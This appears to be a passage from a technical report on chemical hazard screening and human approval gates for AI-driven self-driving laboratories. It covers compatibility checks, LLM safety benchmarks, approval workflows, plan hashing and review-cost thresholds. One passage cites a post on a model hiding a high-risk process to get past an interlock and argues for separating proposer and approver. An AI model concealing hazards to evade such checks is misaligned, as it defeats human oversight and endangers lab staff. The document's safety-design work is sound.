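GHS hazard classes are useful warnings, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that a chemical is safe. The simplest GHS test of an explosive's thermal stability keeps 50 grams at 75 °C for 48 hours, which suits storage and transport, but many reactions run above 100 °C. The GHS also has no hazard statement for solvents that slowly form explosive peroxides. Some safety data sheets omit known hazards. In December 2020, an explosion at Optima Belle in West Virginia killed one person and seriously injured two others, and the Chemical Safety Board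 named an incomplete data sheet as a contributing cause.

Software can also search the molecular structure for groups of atoms associated with explosions, such as the nitro group, −NO₂. Nichols and her colleagues looked at four nitro compounds that resemble TNT, all of which this search would flag. The GHS classes only one of them, the wetted 2,4-dinitrophenylhydrazine, as an explosive. But all four gave off a lot of heat when they decomposed, and one of the other three released more than 3,000 joules per gram.

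A screen for hazard classes and warning groups would not have flagged triallyl phosphate, which has no classic explosive group and which suppliers generally classify as non-hazardous. A researcher who wanted to use it at about 160 to 180 °C first asked a reactive-safety expert. *Bretherick's Handbook of Reactive Chemical Hazards* warned that it could explode when heated, and cited a 1950 report of an explosion that had destroyed a distillation apparatus. The screen therefore also needs a literature search. For manual work, the National Academies' *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) similarly advises researchers to consult further sources on each substance, because most chemical hygiene plans contain only general procedures.

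### Counting the combinations

A reagent can be safe by itself and dangerous with something else on the platform. If the laboratory already stocks n materials, one new reagent creates

n new pairs and n(n − 1)/2 new three-way combinations.

Adding one reagent to a stock of 20 creates 20 new pairs and 190 new three-way combinations. With a stock of 40, it creates 40 and 780. Adding two reagents at once to a stock of 20 creates 41 new pairs, because the two can also be combined with each other, and 400 new three-way combinations. If mixtures can be of any size, adding one reagent to a stock of 20 creates more than a million new combinations.

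A chemist could look up 20 pairs in an afternoon, but nobody will research a million mixtures, most of which will never occur. If the recipe combines the new reagent with four stock materials, only four pairs and six three-way combinations involving it are intended. Each three-way combination still needs its own check, because the third material may catalyse a reaction that is slow between the other two.

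The new reagent may touch materials that the recipe does not list, such as cleaning solvent, residues in shared tubing, seals, metal fittings and, above all, the contents of the waste bottle. If all the reagents drain into the same bottle, the new one can mix with all 20 stock materials there, even if the recipe uses only four. Separate waste containers would reduce the number of pairs to check.

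### Two reagents that caught fire together

*Safety in numbers* (Durvasula, 2021) describes an accident at a place where a pharmaceutical researcher worked before joining Lilly. Chemists were following a patent that called for mixing sodium borohydride with trifluoroacetic acid. The powdered borohydride dissolved rapidly, and the uncontrolled reaction caused a fire. Pellets would have reacted less vigorously. The department discussed the accident at a safety briefing, but it happened again four years later.

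An approved list that covers each reagent separately would have allowed this experiment if both materials were on it. The platform also has to check the combination and, in this case, the form of the borohydride. But a rule forbidding the combination would have blocked a reaction the chemists wanted to run. A chemist at the approval gate could instead have asked for pellets or a different reaction.

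After analysing when chemists needed safety information, Durvasula's team added warnings to the electronic notebook the chemists used to plan experiments. The notebook showed a message when someone planned to use certain compounds, and it could email the safety department about a potentially problematic reaction. Durvasula says this eliminated repeat incidents, but gives no figures, and other changes may have helped. Those warnings went to people who would carry out the reaction themselves, whereas on a self-driving platform nobody may read the message in time, so the software has to hold the proposal.

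### Compatibility checks in VERID

VERID, laboratory software from Google, automates compatibility checks. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a digital twin, a software model that tracks the state of the real equipment. The model records the amount of each reagent in each well.

Before the robot carries out a block of commands, VERID simulates them on a copy of the model. The design includes a compatibility matrix, a table of reagents that must not be mixed, and rejects combinations that could react dangerously. Because the model tracks what is already in a well, the software can check a transfer against both the recipe and the well's actual contents.

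Delley and colleagues tested VERID only with food colouring and water, so the chemical rules were not tested on anything dangerous. When an AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, the simulator's mechanical checks rejected the move because the tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long.

In the same tests, a film of dye stuck to the inside of the pipette tips while the robot was mixing dye in a trough. The film later washed off into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres to a 12-microlitre transfer. The digital twin did not model this film, and the agent found the cause only through extra experiments. Here the result was a wrong measurement, but if a platform reused tips between reactive chemicals, a similar film could bring together two materials that the software had recorded as separate.

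The matrix also needs a way to mark pairs that nobody has assessed. If the software treats an empty cell as "compatible", every new reagent will pass, because its whole row is empty. The software should therefore hold any proposal that includes an unassessed pair for a chemist to review.

### Filling in the matrix

Laboratories can draw on public databases, their own measurements and, increasingly, language models.

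| Source of information | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CAMEO Chemicals | Predicted reactions and precautions for pairs, from a database of about 9,000 hazardous chemicals | Three-way combinations and chemicals not in the database; its predictions are for commercial scale |
| CAS Chemical Safety Library | Hazardous reactions that laboratories have reported | Accidents that nobody reported and combinations that nobody has tried |
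| Calorimetry | Heat from the actual material or mixture | Toxicity, and slow reactions if the test is too short |
| Language model | Any reagent or procedure that someone can describe in words | Hazards that the model fails to recognise, often without any sign of doubt |

CAMEO, a database from two US government agencies, concentrates on hazardous chemicals. *Finding Chemical Safety Information* (2023), a guide from the American Chemical Society's safety division (DCHAS), lists it alongside PubChem, a general database with more than 115 million chemicals. A research laboratory will often want a reagent that CAMEO does not include.

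CAS maintains the Chemical Safety Library, which collects incidents from real laboratories and shares them through PubChem. This makes the library closer to research practice, but it depends on people reporting what went wrong. Stuart (2023) points out in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments* that laboratory work is often novel and that the literature that chemists use for their procedures describes its risks poorly. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that a combination is safe.

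Calorimetry can provide evidence when the databases have none. In differential scanning calorimetry, a chemist heats a few milligrams of a sample in a sealed container and records how much heat the sample absorbs or releases. The result applies to the laboratory's own batch, including its impurities.

One quick test may not be enough, however, because it could end before a delayed reaction begins. When the Dow group tested triallyl phosphate, the first sample burst its container. They then held samples at constant temperatures and found a reaction that started only after a delay and released between 1,000 and 2,000 joules per gram. The delay depended on the age of the sample and the empty space in the container, and was longer at 165 °C than at 160 °C.

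Industrial laboratories use several of these methods together. In *Demonstration of Reactive Hazards Evaluation and Analysis Compilation Tool*, Ezenwa surveyed people in process safety and research groups, who consulted safety data sheets and Bretherick's handbook and collected data on thermal stability and heat of reaction. The survey suggests that laboratory accidents may continue partly because researchers have few tools for a rapid first analysis.

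### Language models as hazard assessors

A language model can read a whole procedure and comment on a reagent that is in no compatibility table. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* presents the latest version of LabSafety Bench, which tests how well models do this kind of work. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. Models must identify hazards, assess risks and predict the consequences of unsafe actions.

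The paper concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory operation and warns of an "illusion of understanding", in which fluent answers lead researchers to trust unsafe advice. Gaulin reports in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* that many leading models struggled with all three kinds of task in realistic scenarios.

Newer models may do better, and a general safety benchmark does not measure how many incompatible reagent pairs a model would miss on a particular platform. A laboratory could measure this by testing the model on pairs known to be safe or dangerous, including some whose safety depends on the reagents' form or concentration.

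LabShield, a benchmark by Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), tests models that process images as well as text. It shows them laboratory scenes from several viewpoints and assesses whether they identify hazards and reason safely about them. These skills are relevant to a robot moving among glassware, but a picture of two closed bottles does not show whether their contents are compatible.

Kang, Leong and colleagues described El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety, in a June 2026 ChemRxiv preprint. Several of them also worked on the Toronto measurement agent, whose checks did not cover chemical hazards. Liu and colleagues suggest that El Agente Seguro could assess those hazards before a researcher approves a campaign's limits.

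They have not yet tested the two systems together, so they cannot say how many hazards the combination would catch. If the optimizer may add reagents during the campaign, the platform would also have to request a new assessment each time.

### Clearing a reagent or flagging it

The evidence supports using these tools to flag reagents, but not to clear new ones without a chemist. A dangerous mixture that is wrongly cleared goes to the equipment without human review, while an unnecessary flag takes some of the reviewer's time.

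Even a fairly good model would sometimes clear a dangerous reagent. Suppose a model recognises 95 per cent of dangerous reagents, and five of the reagents a laboratory adds in a year are dangerous in combination with something already in stock. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that it clears at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the platform holds every experiment with a new reagent for a chemist's approval, whatever the model predicts, such an error cannot release the experiment, although it may still mislead the chemist.

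Even if the tools cannot clear a proposal, they can block known incompatible pairs, find past accidents and show the reviewer which of the 20 new pairs have no data. Using AI to reduce the number of reviews is harder to justify, because some proposals would then go ahead based on the model's output without human review.

The model that proposes a reagent should not be the only check on it. *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists "systemic blindness" among the threats, meaning that a model fails to recognise a high-risk process or even hides one to get past an interlock. If the same model does both jobs, one blind spot can lead it to make a dangerous proposal and then approve it. A separate model may share some of its gaps, but a compatibility table or a calorimeter does not depend on what either model knows.

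### Borderline cases

A reagent keeps the same registry number when the supplier changes, so a check that compares only registry numbers will pass it. But the new product may be a powder instead of pellets, or contain different impurities. After the 1950 report on triallyl phosphate, a reader replied that such compounds could be kept stable with proper handling, including purity requirements and bases to inhibit decomposition. A more acidic batch could behave very differently. The platform can accept a new supplier automatically if the purity, form and additives match the approved entry, and hold the proposal if they differ or the supplier does not state them.

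When a proposal changes a reagent's concentration, the change in hazard can be partly calculated. The AIChE article describes a researcher who wanted to use a 10 per cent graphene oxide paste. In published measurements, the dry material released 1,400 to 1,700 joules per gram, so the paste should release about a tenth of that, and calorimetry confirmed this. The researcher's apparatus could also vent a sudden release of gas, and the work went ahead safely. But the energy per gram would rise again if the paste dried out. Approval of a diluted reagent should therefore include a plan for keeping it diluted on the platform, especially if an open container may stand on a robot's deck for days.

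Structural similarity can be a good reason to flag a reagent, but not to clear one. Musk xylene passed enough of the official tests that the GHS does not class it as an explosive, but it can still detonate, and a chemist who noticed its close resemblance to TNT would have been right to worry. If an unlisted reagent differs from an approved one by a single group of atoms, the platform should hold it, because that group may make it dangerous.

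Unplanned intermediates are the hardest to catch because they do not appear in the proposal. Solvents can form peroxides in storage, and the Dow group suspected that triallyl phosphate forms acids that speed up its own decomposition. In Toronto, the agent found an unexpected carbon-rich impurity in some of the weakest reactions only by analysing the mixtures after they had reacted. Delley and colleagues propose extending VERID to track how a mixture's composition changes from step to step. They aim to detect DNA and RNA synthesis, but the same kind of record could help predict hazardous intermediates if the software included the relevant reactions. Until it does, the platform can at least hold any plan to heat, concentrate or store a mixture that contains an unidentified product.

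## How a proposal is held, reviewed and released

A flagged proposal stays in a database as a set of experimental settings until someone decides what to do with it. The platform needs to distinguish proposals that a chemist has rejected from those nobody has read, so a status of "approved" or "not approved" is not enough.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The optimizer has picked the settings and the software is checking them | The run, or flagged if a trigger fires |
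| Flagged | A trigger has fired and the software is collecting information for the reviewer | Held |
| Held | The reviewer has the request but has not decided | Approved, amended, rejected or expired |
| Approved | An authorized person has accepted this exact plan | The run, after a last check of the equipment |
| Amended | The reviewer has changed the plan | Proposed, as a new version |
| Rejected | The reviewer has refused the plan | No run |
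| Expired | Nobody decided in time, or circumstances changed | No run, unless someone submits the plan again |

When a reviewer amends a plan, the software should check the new version against every trigger again, because reviewers make mistakes too. A chemist who lowers a concentration can mix up units, as a student at Texas Tech once did.

When a reviewer rejects a proposal, the software should give the optimizer a forbidden region and no yield. If it reports a yield of zero, the optimizer's surrogate model will treat the conditions as unproductive, although nobody has tested them. If it rules out only the exact settings, the optimizer may propose 99 °C instead of 100 °C. *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treated failed measurements similarly. During a five-day campaign on the flow-chemistry platform RoboChem-Flex, its AI agent added a result to the surrogate model only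 if the analysis had passed its quality check and given a finite yield.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The flow reactor from the earlier example shows why a bare request is not enough. The optimizer proposes 100 °C, 2 M and 6 minutes, and the laboratory has used each of those values before. A chemist who sees only the three numbers may not notice anything unusual. A useful request would look more like this:

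| Item | Entry for this proposal |
|---|---|
| Nearest validated run | 70 °C, 1.25 M, 6 minutes. The proposal is 30 °C hotter and 0.75 M more concentrated |
| Reason for the flag | Outside the convex hull: the laboratory has never combined 100 °C with 2 M |
| Predicted hazard | Adiabatic rise of 167 K, to 267 °C. The mixture begins to decompose at 180 °C |
| Worst credible outcome | The cooling fails while the reactor is full, the mixture decomposes and the reactor bursts |
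| Not known | How much heat and gas the decomposition would release |

The worst credible outcome is the most serious result of a plausible failure, such as a cooling pump stopping. It depends on the amount of material, so the request should state that amount too. The intended reaction can release at most 3 kJ in a 10-millilitre reactor and 300 kJ in a one-litre vessel.

The chemist can use this information to revise the proposal, as well as to approve or reject it. Lowering the concentration to 0.75 M, for example, would reduce the worst-case temperature to about 163 °C, below the decomposition point. The new conditions would still lie outside the hull and need approval, but they would be much easier to justify.

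Tobias and Wahab want the review to cover the hazards of the raw materials, how people will handle, mix and dispose of them, and how the laboratory would detect and contain a spill and shut down safely. They also urge developers to add visual symbols and short plain-language summaries.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an AI agent for computer-based research and offers a format for approval requests. Each question to a person has an identifier, a set of choices with descriptions, a recommendation and the facts behind it. A laboratory could copy the format, but a wrong answer is usually harder to undo in a reactor than in software.

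The request should also state what the software has checked. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) separates three kinds of validity in a scientific workflow: whether the data have the right structure, whether the steps follow the protocol, and whether the evidence answers the scientific question. Software can check the first two, but the third requires knowledge of the field. A reviewer may take a column of green ticks as evidence of chemical safety when the ticks mean only that the file is complete and the heater can reach 100 °C.

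Those simpler checks are still worth making before review. In Toronto, the software checked that the instrument could run the proposed method before showing the researcher the approval panel, so nobody had to review an unworkable method.

### Who may approve

The agent that makes a proposal must not be able to approve it. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) describes earlier work by Strickland and colleagues that separates "conversational authority", which lets a language model interpret what the user wants, from "execution authority", which controls whether anything happens. The paper's own design also includes human validation gates before execution.

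Tobias and Wahab want the responsible person to know about the experiment, but sometimes one person doesn't know everything necessary. A chemist working from home can judge a reaction but cannot see whether a colleague has put the right vial in position 7. On RoboChem-Flex, a technician must log in locally and certify the vial layout before any chemistry can begin. That technician may not be qualified to judge the reaction, so a platform may need approval from both the chemist and the technician.

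The chemist who wants the result often understands the proposal best, but may also accept more risk to get it. At Texas Tech, the students who chose the 10-gram batch wanted enough material for all their tests. Requiring a second approver from outside the project makes sense for proposals whose worst credible outcome includes serious injury.

### When nobody answers

The reviewer may be asleep when the optimizer flags a proposal, so the platform must not treat the lack of a reply as approval. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a system in which users can authorize an agent to continue without asking, but a person must always confirm high-risk actions and grant permissions.

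A proposal can safely wait indefinitely, but it can block the platform while it waits. The same software agent therefore records whether anyone is available to answer, and can stop spending money if nobody is. A laboratory could use its duty rota in a similar way, sending the request to a deputy if the first reviewer is unavailable and, if there is no deputy, holding it until morning or letting it expire.

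The expiry time should depend on what can change while the proposal waits. A stock solution may degrade or lose solvent, or a colleague may refill a bottle from a different batch. Approvals should expire for the same reasons. If a chemist approves a plan on Monday and the platform runs it on Friday, the solution may no longer be the one the chemist assessed.

While an experiment is held, the optimizer can continue proposing others within the validated conditions. The software should mark the held experiment as pending so that the optimizer doesn't keep submitting it. In Liu and colleagues' work in Toronto, a check for repeated identical calls stopped the agent three times.

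### Keeping the equipment safe during a hold

Software is easy to pause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how LangGraph, a toolkit for building AI agents, saves a task's state, waits hours or days for a person, and resumes from the saved point. But a reaction mixture keeps reacting during the wait, and its solvent may evaporate or solids may settle and block a tube.

Holding a proposal before the pumps start avoids most of this, but the previous mixture may still be in the reactor. Simply stopping the pumps could make things worse, because the mixture would stay in the heated section and its residence time could stretch from 6 minutes to a whole night. A safer sequence is to stop the reagents, keep pumping solvent until the reactor is clear, and then switch off the heater.

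Industrial batch plants have long distinguished between reaching a safe pause and staying in it. The International Society of Automation's standard *Batch Control* (2010) includes a reference model of such states. A summary by the automation company E Tech Group, *part 3 of 3 understanding s88 states*, lists "Holding" as a transient state and "Held" as a quiescent one. In a laboratory, the solvent flush would be part of Holding, and the reactor would be Held once it was cold and clean. An operator can restart, stop or abort a held batch, according to Rockwell Automation's *Hold a batch*.

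This practice transfers only partly to research. Plant engineers usually run a known recipe and can work out where it is safe to pause, but chemists may not know how long a new intermediate will keep. If a later step in a synthesis is likely to need approval, the laboratory should ask for it before the first step or pause at an intermediate known to be stable.

A hold can also tie up equipment. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that runs A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic materials from powders. Each task reserves the furnaces and robots it needs, releases them when it finishes, and can notify an operator if it needs help. If a task reserved a furnace and then waited for approval, no other task could use that furnace. A cold powder can wait on a rack, so the task should get approval before it reserves the furnace.

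Waiting carried little chemical risk in Toronto because chemists had stopped the reactions with sodium thiosulfate and filtered the mixtures before the agent began choosing samples.

### Approving one exact version

An approval applies only to the plan the reviewer saw. If someone then changes the concentration, swaps a reagent or edits the code, the result is a new plan that nobody has approved.

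Software can enforce this with a hash, a short code that it calculates from the plan file. In practice, any change to the file gives a different hash. The gate stores the hash with the reviewer's name and the time. The platform recalculates it just before the run and puts the plan back on hold if the hash has changed. The file should include everything that affects safety: the reagents and their forms, the quantities, the order of addition, the temperatures, the control code and the alarm settings.

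The reviewer should approve the final request to the robot, and the hash should cover that request rather than the optimizer's original row of numbers. On RoboChem-Flex, the agent translates each of the optimizer's suggestions into a request by replacing reagent names with the platform's identifiers, converting the residence time into other units and adding fixed settings. A mistake in any of these steps could turn a safe suggestion into a dangerous request. Müller and colleagues had the agent show the operator a translated request before contacting any hardware.

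Most chemists will not read control code line by line, so they depend on a summary, which may leave out something the code does. A language model that writes a fluent but incomplete summary could mislead even a careful reviewer. A fixed program that fills in a template from the final request would be more reliable.

Each approval also needs an identifier. Without one, a "yes" meant for one held proposal could release another. Müller and colleagues also connected their agent to RAISE, a platform that measures how droplets spread on surfaces. The link did not label requests and responses, so the software ran one experiment at a time to avoid matching a result to the wrong formulation.

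A hash cannot detect that somebody has loaded the wrong bottle. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) partly addresses this with a camera above the robot's deck. Software compares the camera's view of each position with the protocol and reports whether the labware is correct, missing, in the wrong place or not part of the protocol. The operator can check the report before starting the run. The system works independently of the robot's controller, so it cannot stop a run by itself. Recognizing labware also does not establish what is inside it.

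### When a successful run should enlarge the envelope

Suppose the chemist approves the run at 100 °C and 2 M, and it goes well. If the laboratory adds that run to its tested points and recalculates the convex hull, the region of temperature and concentration that needs no approval at 6 minutes doubles. It now includes 95 °C and 1.9 M, which nobody has tried or reviewed. The heat calculation still gives a worst case of 267 °C at the new corner, because the successful run did not test what happens when the cooling fails.

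Approving a run and enlarging the envelope of validated conditions should be separate decisions, because approving a run accepts a risk once, perhaps with a chemist watching, while enlarging the envelope lets the platform take that risk repeatedly without further approval. The decision to enlarge should depend on the measured temperature and pressure, the amount of material, and whether the calculated worst case is acceptable, not on a good yield. In many cases, the laboratory should add only the tested conditions, at the tested scale.

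Mathematicians have a rule for enlarging a safe region automatically. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses it in a method called SafeOpt, for tuning robots. The method starts from settings that people know to be safe and assumes that the safety margin cannot change faster than a fixed rate L. It accepts a new setting x′ if some safe setting x satisfies

m(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

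where m(x) is a cautious estimate of the margin at x, and d is the distance between the two settings.

In a flow reactor, the margin could be the gap between the hottest point in the mixture and a limit of 150 °C. If the mixture peaks at 120 °C when the reactor is set to 100 °C, the margin is 30 °C. If the peak rises by at most 2 °C for each degree added to the setting, the next run can be up to 15 °C hotter. If that run, at 115 °C, peaks at 140 °C, the margin falls to 10 °C and the next step can be at most 5 °C. The steps get smaller as the peak approaches the limit.

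The result depends on L. If the peak rises by 3 °C per degree, the first step would take it to 165 °C, well over the limit. The peak temperature can climb much more steeply as a reaction approaches runaway, so a value of L measured under mild conditions may be too low. L can also be too high to be useful. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case rate is typically so large that it prevents the region from growing.

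The software may not provide the theoretical protection, either. Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that implementations typically replace the theory's error bounds with rules of thumb, which invalidates all the safety guarantees. The rule also assumes that the margin changes smoothly, which makes no sense for a change of reagent. A laboratory can use such a calculation to suggest an enlargement, but a chemist should decide whether to accept it.

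### Drift through small steps

Each extension of the validated range can look reasonable even when the total change does not. Suppose a laboratory lets its platform go 5 °C above the hottest successful run, starting from 100 °C. After 12 successful runs, each using the full 5 °C, the platform is working at 160 °C.

The adiabatic temperature rise at 0.5 M is about 42 K, so a run at the initial 100 °C could reach 142 °C in the worst case. At the eighth step, to 140 °C, the worst case is 182 °C, which is past the decomposition point. The run will probably still succeed because the cooling works, and that success will then justify the ninth step. A reviewer who sees only the difference from the nearest validated run would see a 5 °C increase at each step.

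The request should therefore also show the difference from a fixed baseline, the last set of conditions the laboratory assessed in full. In this example, the eighth request would read "40 °C above the baseline". The laboratory can also limit the total change, say to 15 °C, and require a new hazard assessment before anyone exceeds that limit. Repeating the heat calculation at every step would have revealed this problem, but not a hazard that the calculation leaves out.

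A similar case in the RoboChem-Flex campaign involved a quality limit. The software rejected the result of experiment 19 because a peak in the spectrum was too broad, at 0.278 ppm (a unit of position in the spectrum) against a limit of 0.2. A retry gave 0.215, and the agent advised against automatically retrying the same conditions. The operator asked for one more attempt, which passed at 0.110 and gave a yield of 45 per cent. For the next campaign, the operator allowed up to three retries per suggestion.

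This was a sensible response to an unreliable measurement and put nobody at risk, but it turned a one-off exception into a standing rule. If the platform had been repeating runs that set off a pressure alarm, the same decision would have been dangerous.

### Approving every plan or approving a campaign once

An approval can cover anything from one experiment to a whole campaign. Tobias and Wahab want people to approve every plan and all code because they do not trust AI enough to put it in charge of safety. They also want to keep a person accountable. No legal system holds a machine liable for damage, so anyone harmed by an experiment needs a human to hold liable. They fear that a single prominent accident could hold back the whole field.

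Liu and colleagues argue that many decisions between experiments need expertise but are repetitive, and that an agent can make them within limits that a researcher sets. This frees the researcher to handle exceptional cases. Requiring approval for every decision would also put a person back into every cycle and delay it.

The two positions differ less when there are few choices. In Toronto, the approved campaign consisted of a list of wells, one instrument method and one injection volume, so the researcher could assess every possible injection in advance. A chemist cannot list every combination of temperature, concentration and time, but may be able to assess the worst one. Checking the hottest, most concentrated conditions covers the whole region if the hazard always increases with temperature and concentration, but misses the worst case if the hazard peaks at intermediate values, as it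 does for methane in air.

Tobias and Wahab's rule is safer once the optimizer is allowed to add reagents or widen its own ranges. But the rule comes from a review of the field rather than an experiment, and it works only if the reviewers examine what they approve.

### The Toronto campaign

Liu and colleagues applied whole-campaign approval to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC–MS) instrument, which separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. They wanted to find which of six oxidant systems produced the largest amount of an orange dye-like compound. Chemists prepared 24 reactions and four controls by hand.

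The researcher gave one approval, which covered the campaign's objective, wells, method, injection volume and maximum number of injections. A separate switch allowed the agent to act, and the researcher could turn it off at any time. While on, it also let the agent submit single injections outside a campaign. The agent had made 11 of these before the researcher approved the campaign, and they did not count towards the campaign's limit. A laboratory that relies on campaign limits should check whether the agent can also run the equipment outside a campaign.

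The 12 requests that the software refused or deferred, among 465 tool calls, failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The same call repeated | 3 |
| Well already in the queue | 3 |
| Campaign already created | 2 |
| Another session using the instrument | 2 |
| Permission to act switched off | 1 |
| Instrument queue full | 1 |

All 12 requests came in the first 52 minutes. Software on the laboratory server stopped nine of them, and a separate service on the instrument's own computer stopped the other three. The separate service is valuable because it can catch requests that the server software lets through.

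During the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If every injection had needed its own approval, those 13 wells would have waited until someone answered.

The weakest point was that the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 outside the approval step, so that the agent could measure every well. A hash of the approved plan would have exposed the mismatch and stopped the next injection until the researcher approved the new limit. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so it did not need the increase.

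The limit may also affect how an agent behaves. Liu and colleagues replayed the campaign with stored data and different injection limits. With tighter limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections allowed, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st, though they ran the 28-injection case only once.

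The campaign did not test chemical safety, because the checks were operational and the agent prepared no reactions. The agent's worst mistake would probably have been a wasted injection. Nobody used the emergency stop, which blocks new submissions but lets an injection already under way finish. Liu and colleagues have not yet tested a pause for human review.

They next want the agent to choose new conditions, which an operator or an automated system would prepare. Approving such a campaign would authorize new reactions, so its limits would have to cover quantities, heat and incompatible reagents in addition to wells and injections.

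## Calculating when review is worth its cost in time

A review takes a chemist's time and may leave the platform idle, so a laboratory has to decide which proposals are risky enough to justify one. It can compare the expected result of reviewing a proposal with the expected result of running it unreviewed.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the proposed run is hazardous | Varies |
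| L | Loss if a hazardous run goes ahead | $100,000 |
| c | Cost of one review, including any delay it causes | $50 |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches a hazardous proposal | 0.8 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer rejects a safe proposal | 0.05 |
| V | Value of a safe run | $200 |

A hazardous run here means one that would cause the loss L if it went ahead.

### From expected costs to a threshold

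If the platform runs the proposal without review, the laboratory gains V when the run is safe and loses L when it is hazardous. The expected result is

(1 − p)V − pL

With a review, the laboratory pays c, loses the value of the safe runs that the chemist wrongly rejects, and suffers only the hazards that the chemist misses:

(1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)L − c

Review pays when the second result is larger than the first, which simplifies to

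p > (c + fV) ÷ (dL + fV)

In the example, this is 60 ÷ 80,010, or about 0.075 per cent. That is one hazardous run in 1,333.

If the chemist reviews 1,333 proposals at this level of risk, one will be hazardous on average. The reviews cost about $66,700, and the chemist wrongly rejects about 67 safe runs, together worth $13,300. The total cost of about $80,000 equals the expected benefit of an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a $100,000 loss.

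If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent of hazards, the threshold rises to about 0.30 per cent. A weaker reviewer therefore justifies fewer reviews, because each one takes as much time as before and prevents a quarter as many accidents. Proposals between 0.075 and 0.30 per cent would then go unreviewed though they are as risky as before, so the laboratory has to protect itself in other ways, such as smaller quantities, shields and interlocks, which reduce L. If these cut L to $10,000, the threshold for the better reviewer rises to about 0.75 per cent, and fewer proposals need review because an accident would do less damage.

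The value of d is not fixed, since reviewers tend to catch fewer hazards as the number of reviews grows. The value of c is easier to measure. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours on reasoning for 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. They were planning experiments rather than checking their safety, so this figure is only a rough estimate of c.

### Refusing without review

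A laboratory can also refuse a risky proposal without reviewing it. Doctors face a similar choice between testing a patient, treating without testing, and doing neither. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) describes the medical version, which Pauker and Kassirer developed in 1975 and 1980. The medical formula for the testing threshold is the same as the one above if a hazard corresponds to a disease, a review to a test, and a refusal to treatment.

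The medical analysis also gives an upper limit, beyond which refusing the run is better than reviewing it:

p = ((1 − f)V − c) ÷ ((1 − f)V + (1 − d)L)

This level is about 0.69 per cent for a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of hazards. Above it, the losses from hazards the reviewer would miss exceed the value of the run.

| Reviewer catches | Run without review | Review | Refuse without review |
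|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of hazards | Below 0.075% | 0.075% to 0.69% | Above 0.69% |
| 20% of hazards | Below 0.20% | Never | Above 0.20% |

For the weaker reviewer, the upper limit of 0.17 per cent is below the lower limit, so review is never the best choice. The laboratory should run proposals with a risk below 0.20 per cent and refuse the rest. At these costs, review is not worthwhile at any level of risk unless the reviewer catches at least about 30 per cent of hazards.

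The upper limit depends heavily on V. If an unusual experiment is worth $2,000, review by the better chemist is the best choice from 0.19 to 8.4 per cent. Approval gates are therefore most useful for experiments that are both risky and valuable, and a laboratory that treats every run as worth $200 will refuse some it should have reviewed.

The same method can be used to decide whether a second review is worth the time. If the first chemist approves a proposal that had a 0.5 per cent chance of being hazardous, the chance falls to about 0.11 per cent. This is still above the 0.075 per cent threshold, so a second review is worthwhile. It is not worthwhile when the initial chance is below about 0.36 per cent. Böttcher and Felder assume that the results of different tests are independent once the patient's condition is known, but note that real results may be correlated. Two chemists from the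 same group may well miss the same hazard, which would make the second review less useful.

### When nobody knows the probability

The formula requires a value for p, but laboratories rarely have a good estimate. AIChE's *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia* notes that the Chemical Safety Board reported 120 incidents in academic research laboratories over 17 years. It adds that the low number may mean accidents are rare or laboratories under-report them. Even with a complete count, calculating a probability would require the number of experiments, and an average over all experiments would be a poor guide to the risk of an unusual one.

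A laboratory's own safety record doesn't help much either. After 1,000 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is four times the threshold. Showing that the rate is below the 0.075 per cent threshold would take about 4,000 accident-free runs under comparable conditions, and a proposal outside the validated envelope has few or no comparable runs.

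Uncertainty about p can justify a review even when the best estimate is low. Suppose the software estimates a 0.01 per cent chance of a hazard, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its estimate is wrong about the chemistry and the true figure is 1 per cent. The weighted average is about 0.11 per cent, which is above the threshold, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong.

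The threshold also assumes that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that hazards occur in about 1 per cent of the runs for which the software estimates a 1 per cent risk. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, which derives a similar threshold for medical decisions, states this condition. If the software's estimates are ten times too low, a laboratory could release dangerous runs even if it has calculated the threshold precisely.

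### When the loss is catastrophic

If an accident could cost $10 million, the threshold for review falls to an accident probability of about 0.00075 per cent, or one in 133,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 400,000 accident-free runs, or 15 years of continuous operation at one experiment every 20 minutes, so no laboratory can tell from experience whether a proposal's risk is above or below the threshold.

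Putting such a loss into an average also treats one death as equivalent to a large enough number of skipped reviews, even though the laboratory gets the extra results and someone else may suffer the injury. A small laboratory may not survive a single major accident, so it can't rely on losses and savings balancing over thousands of runs.

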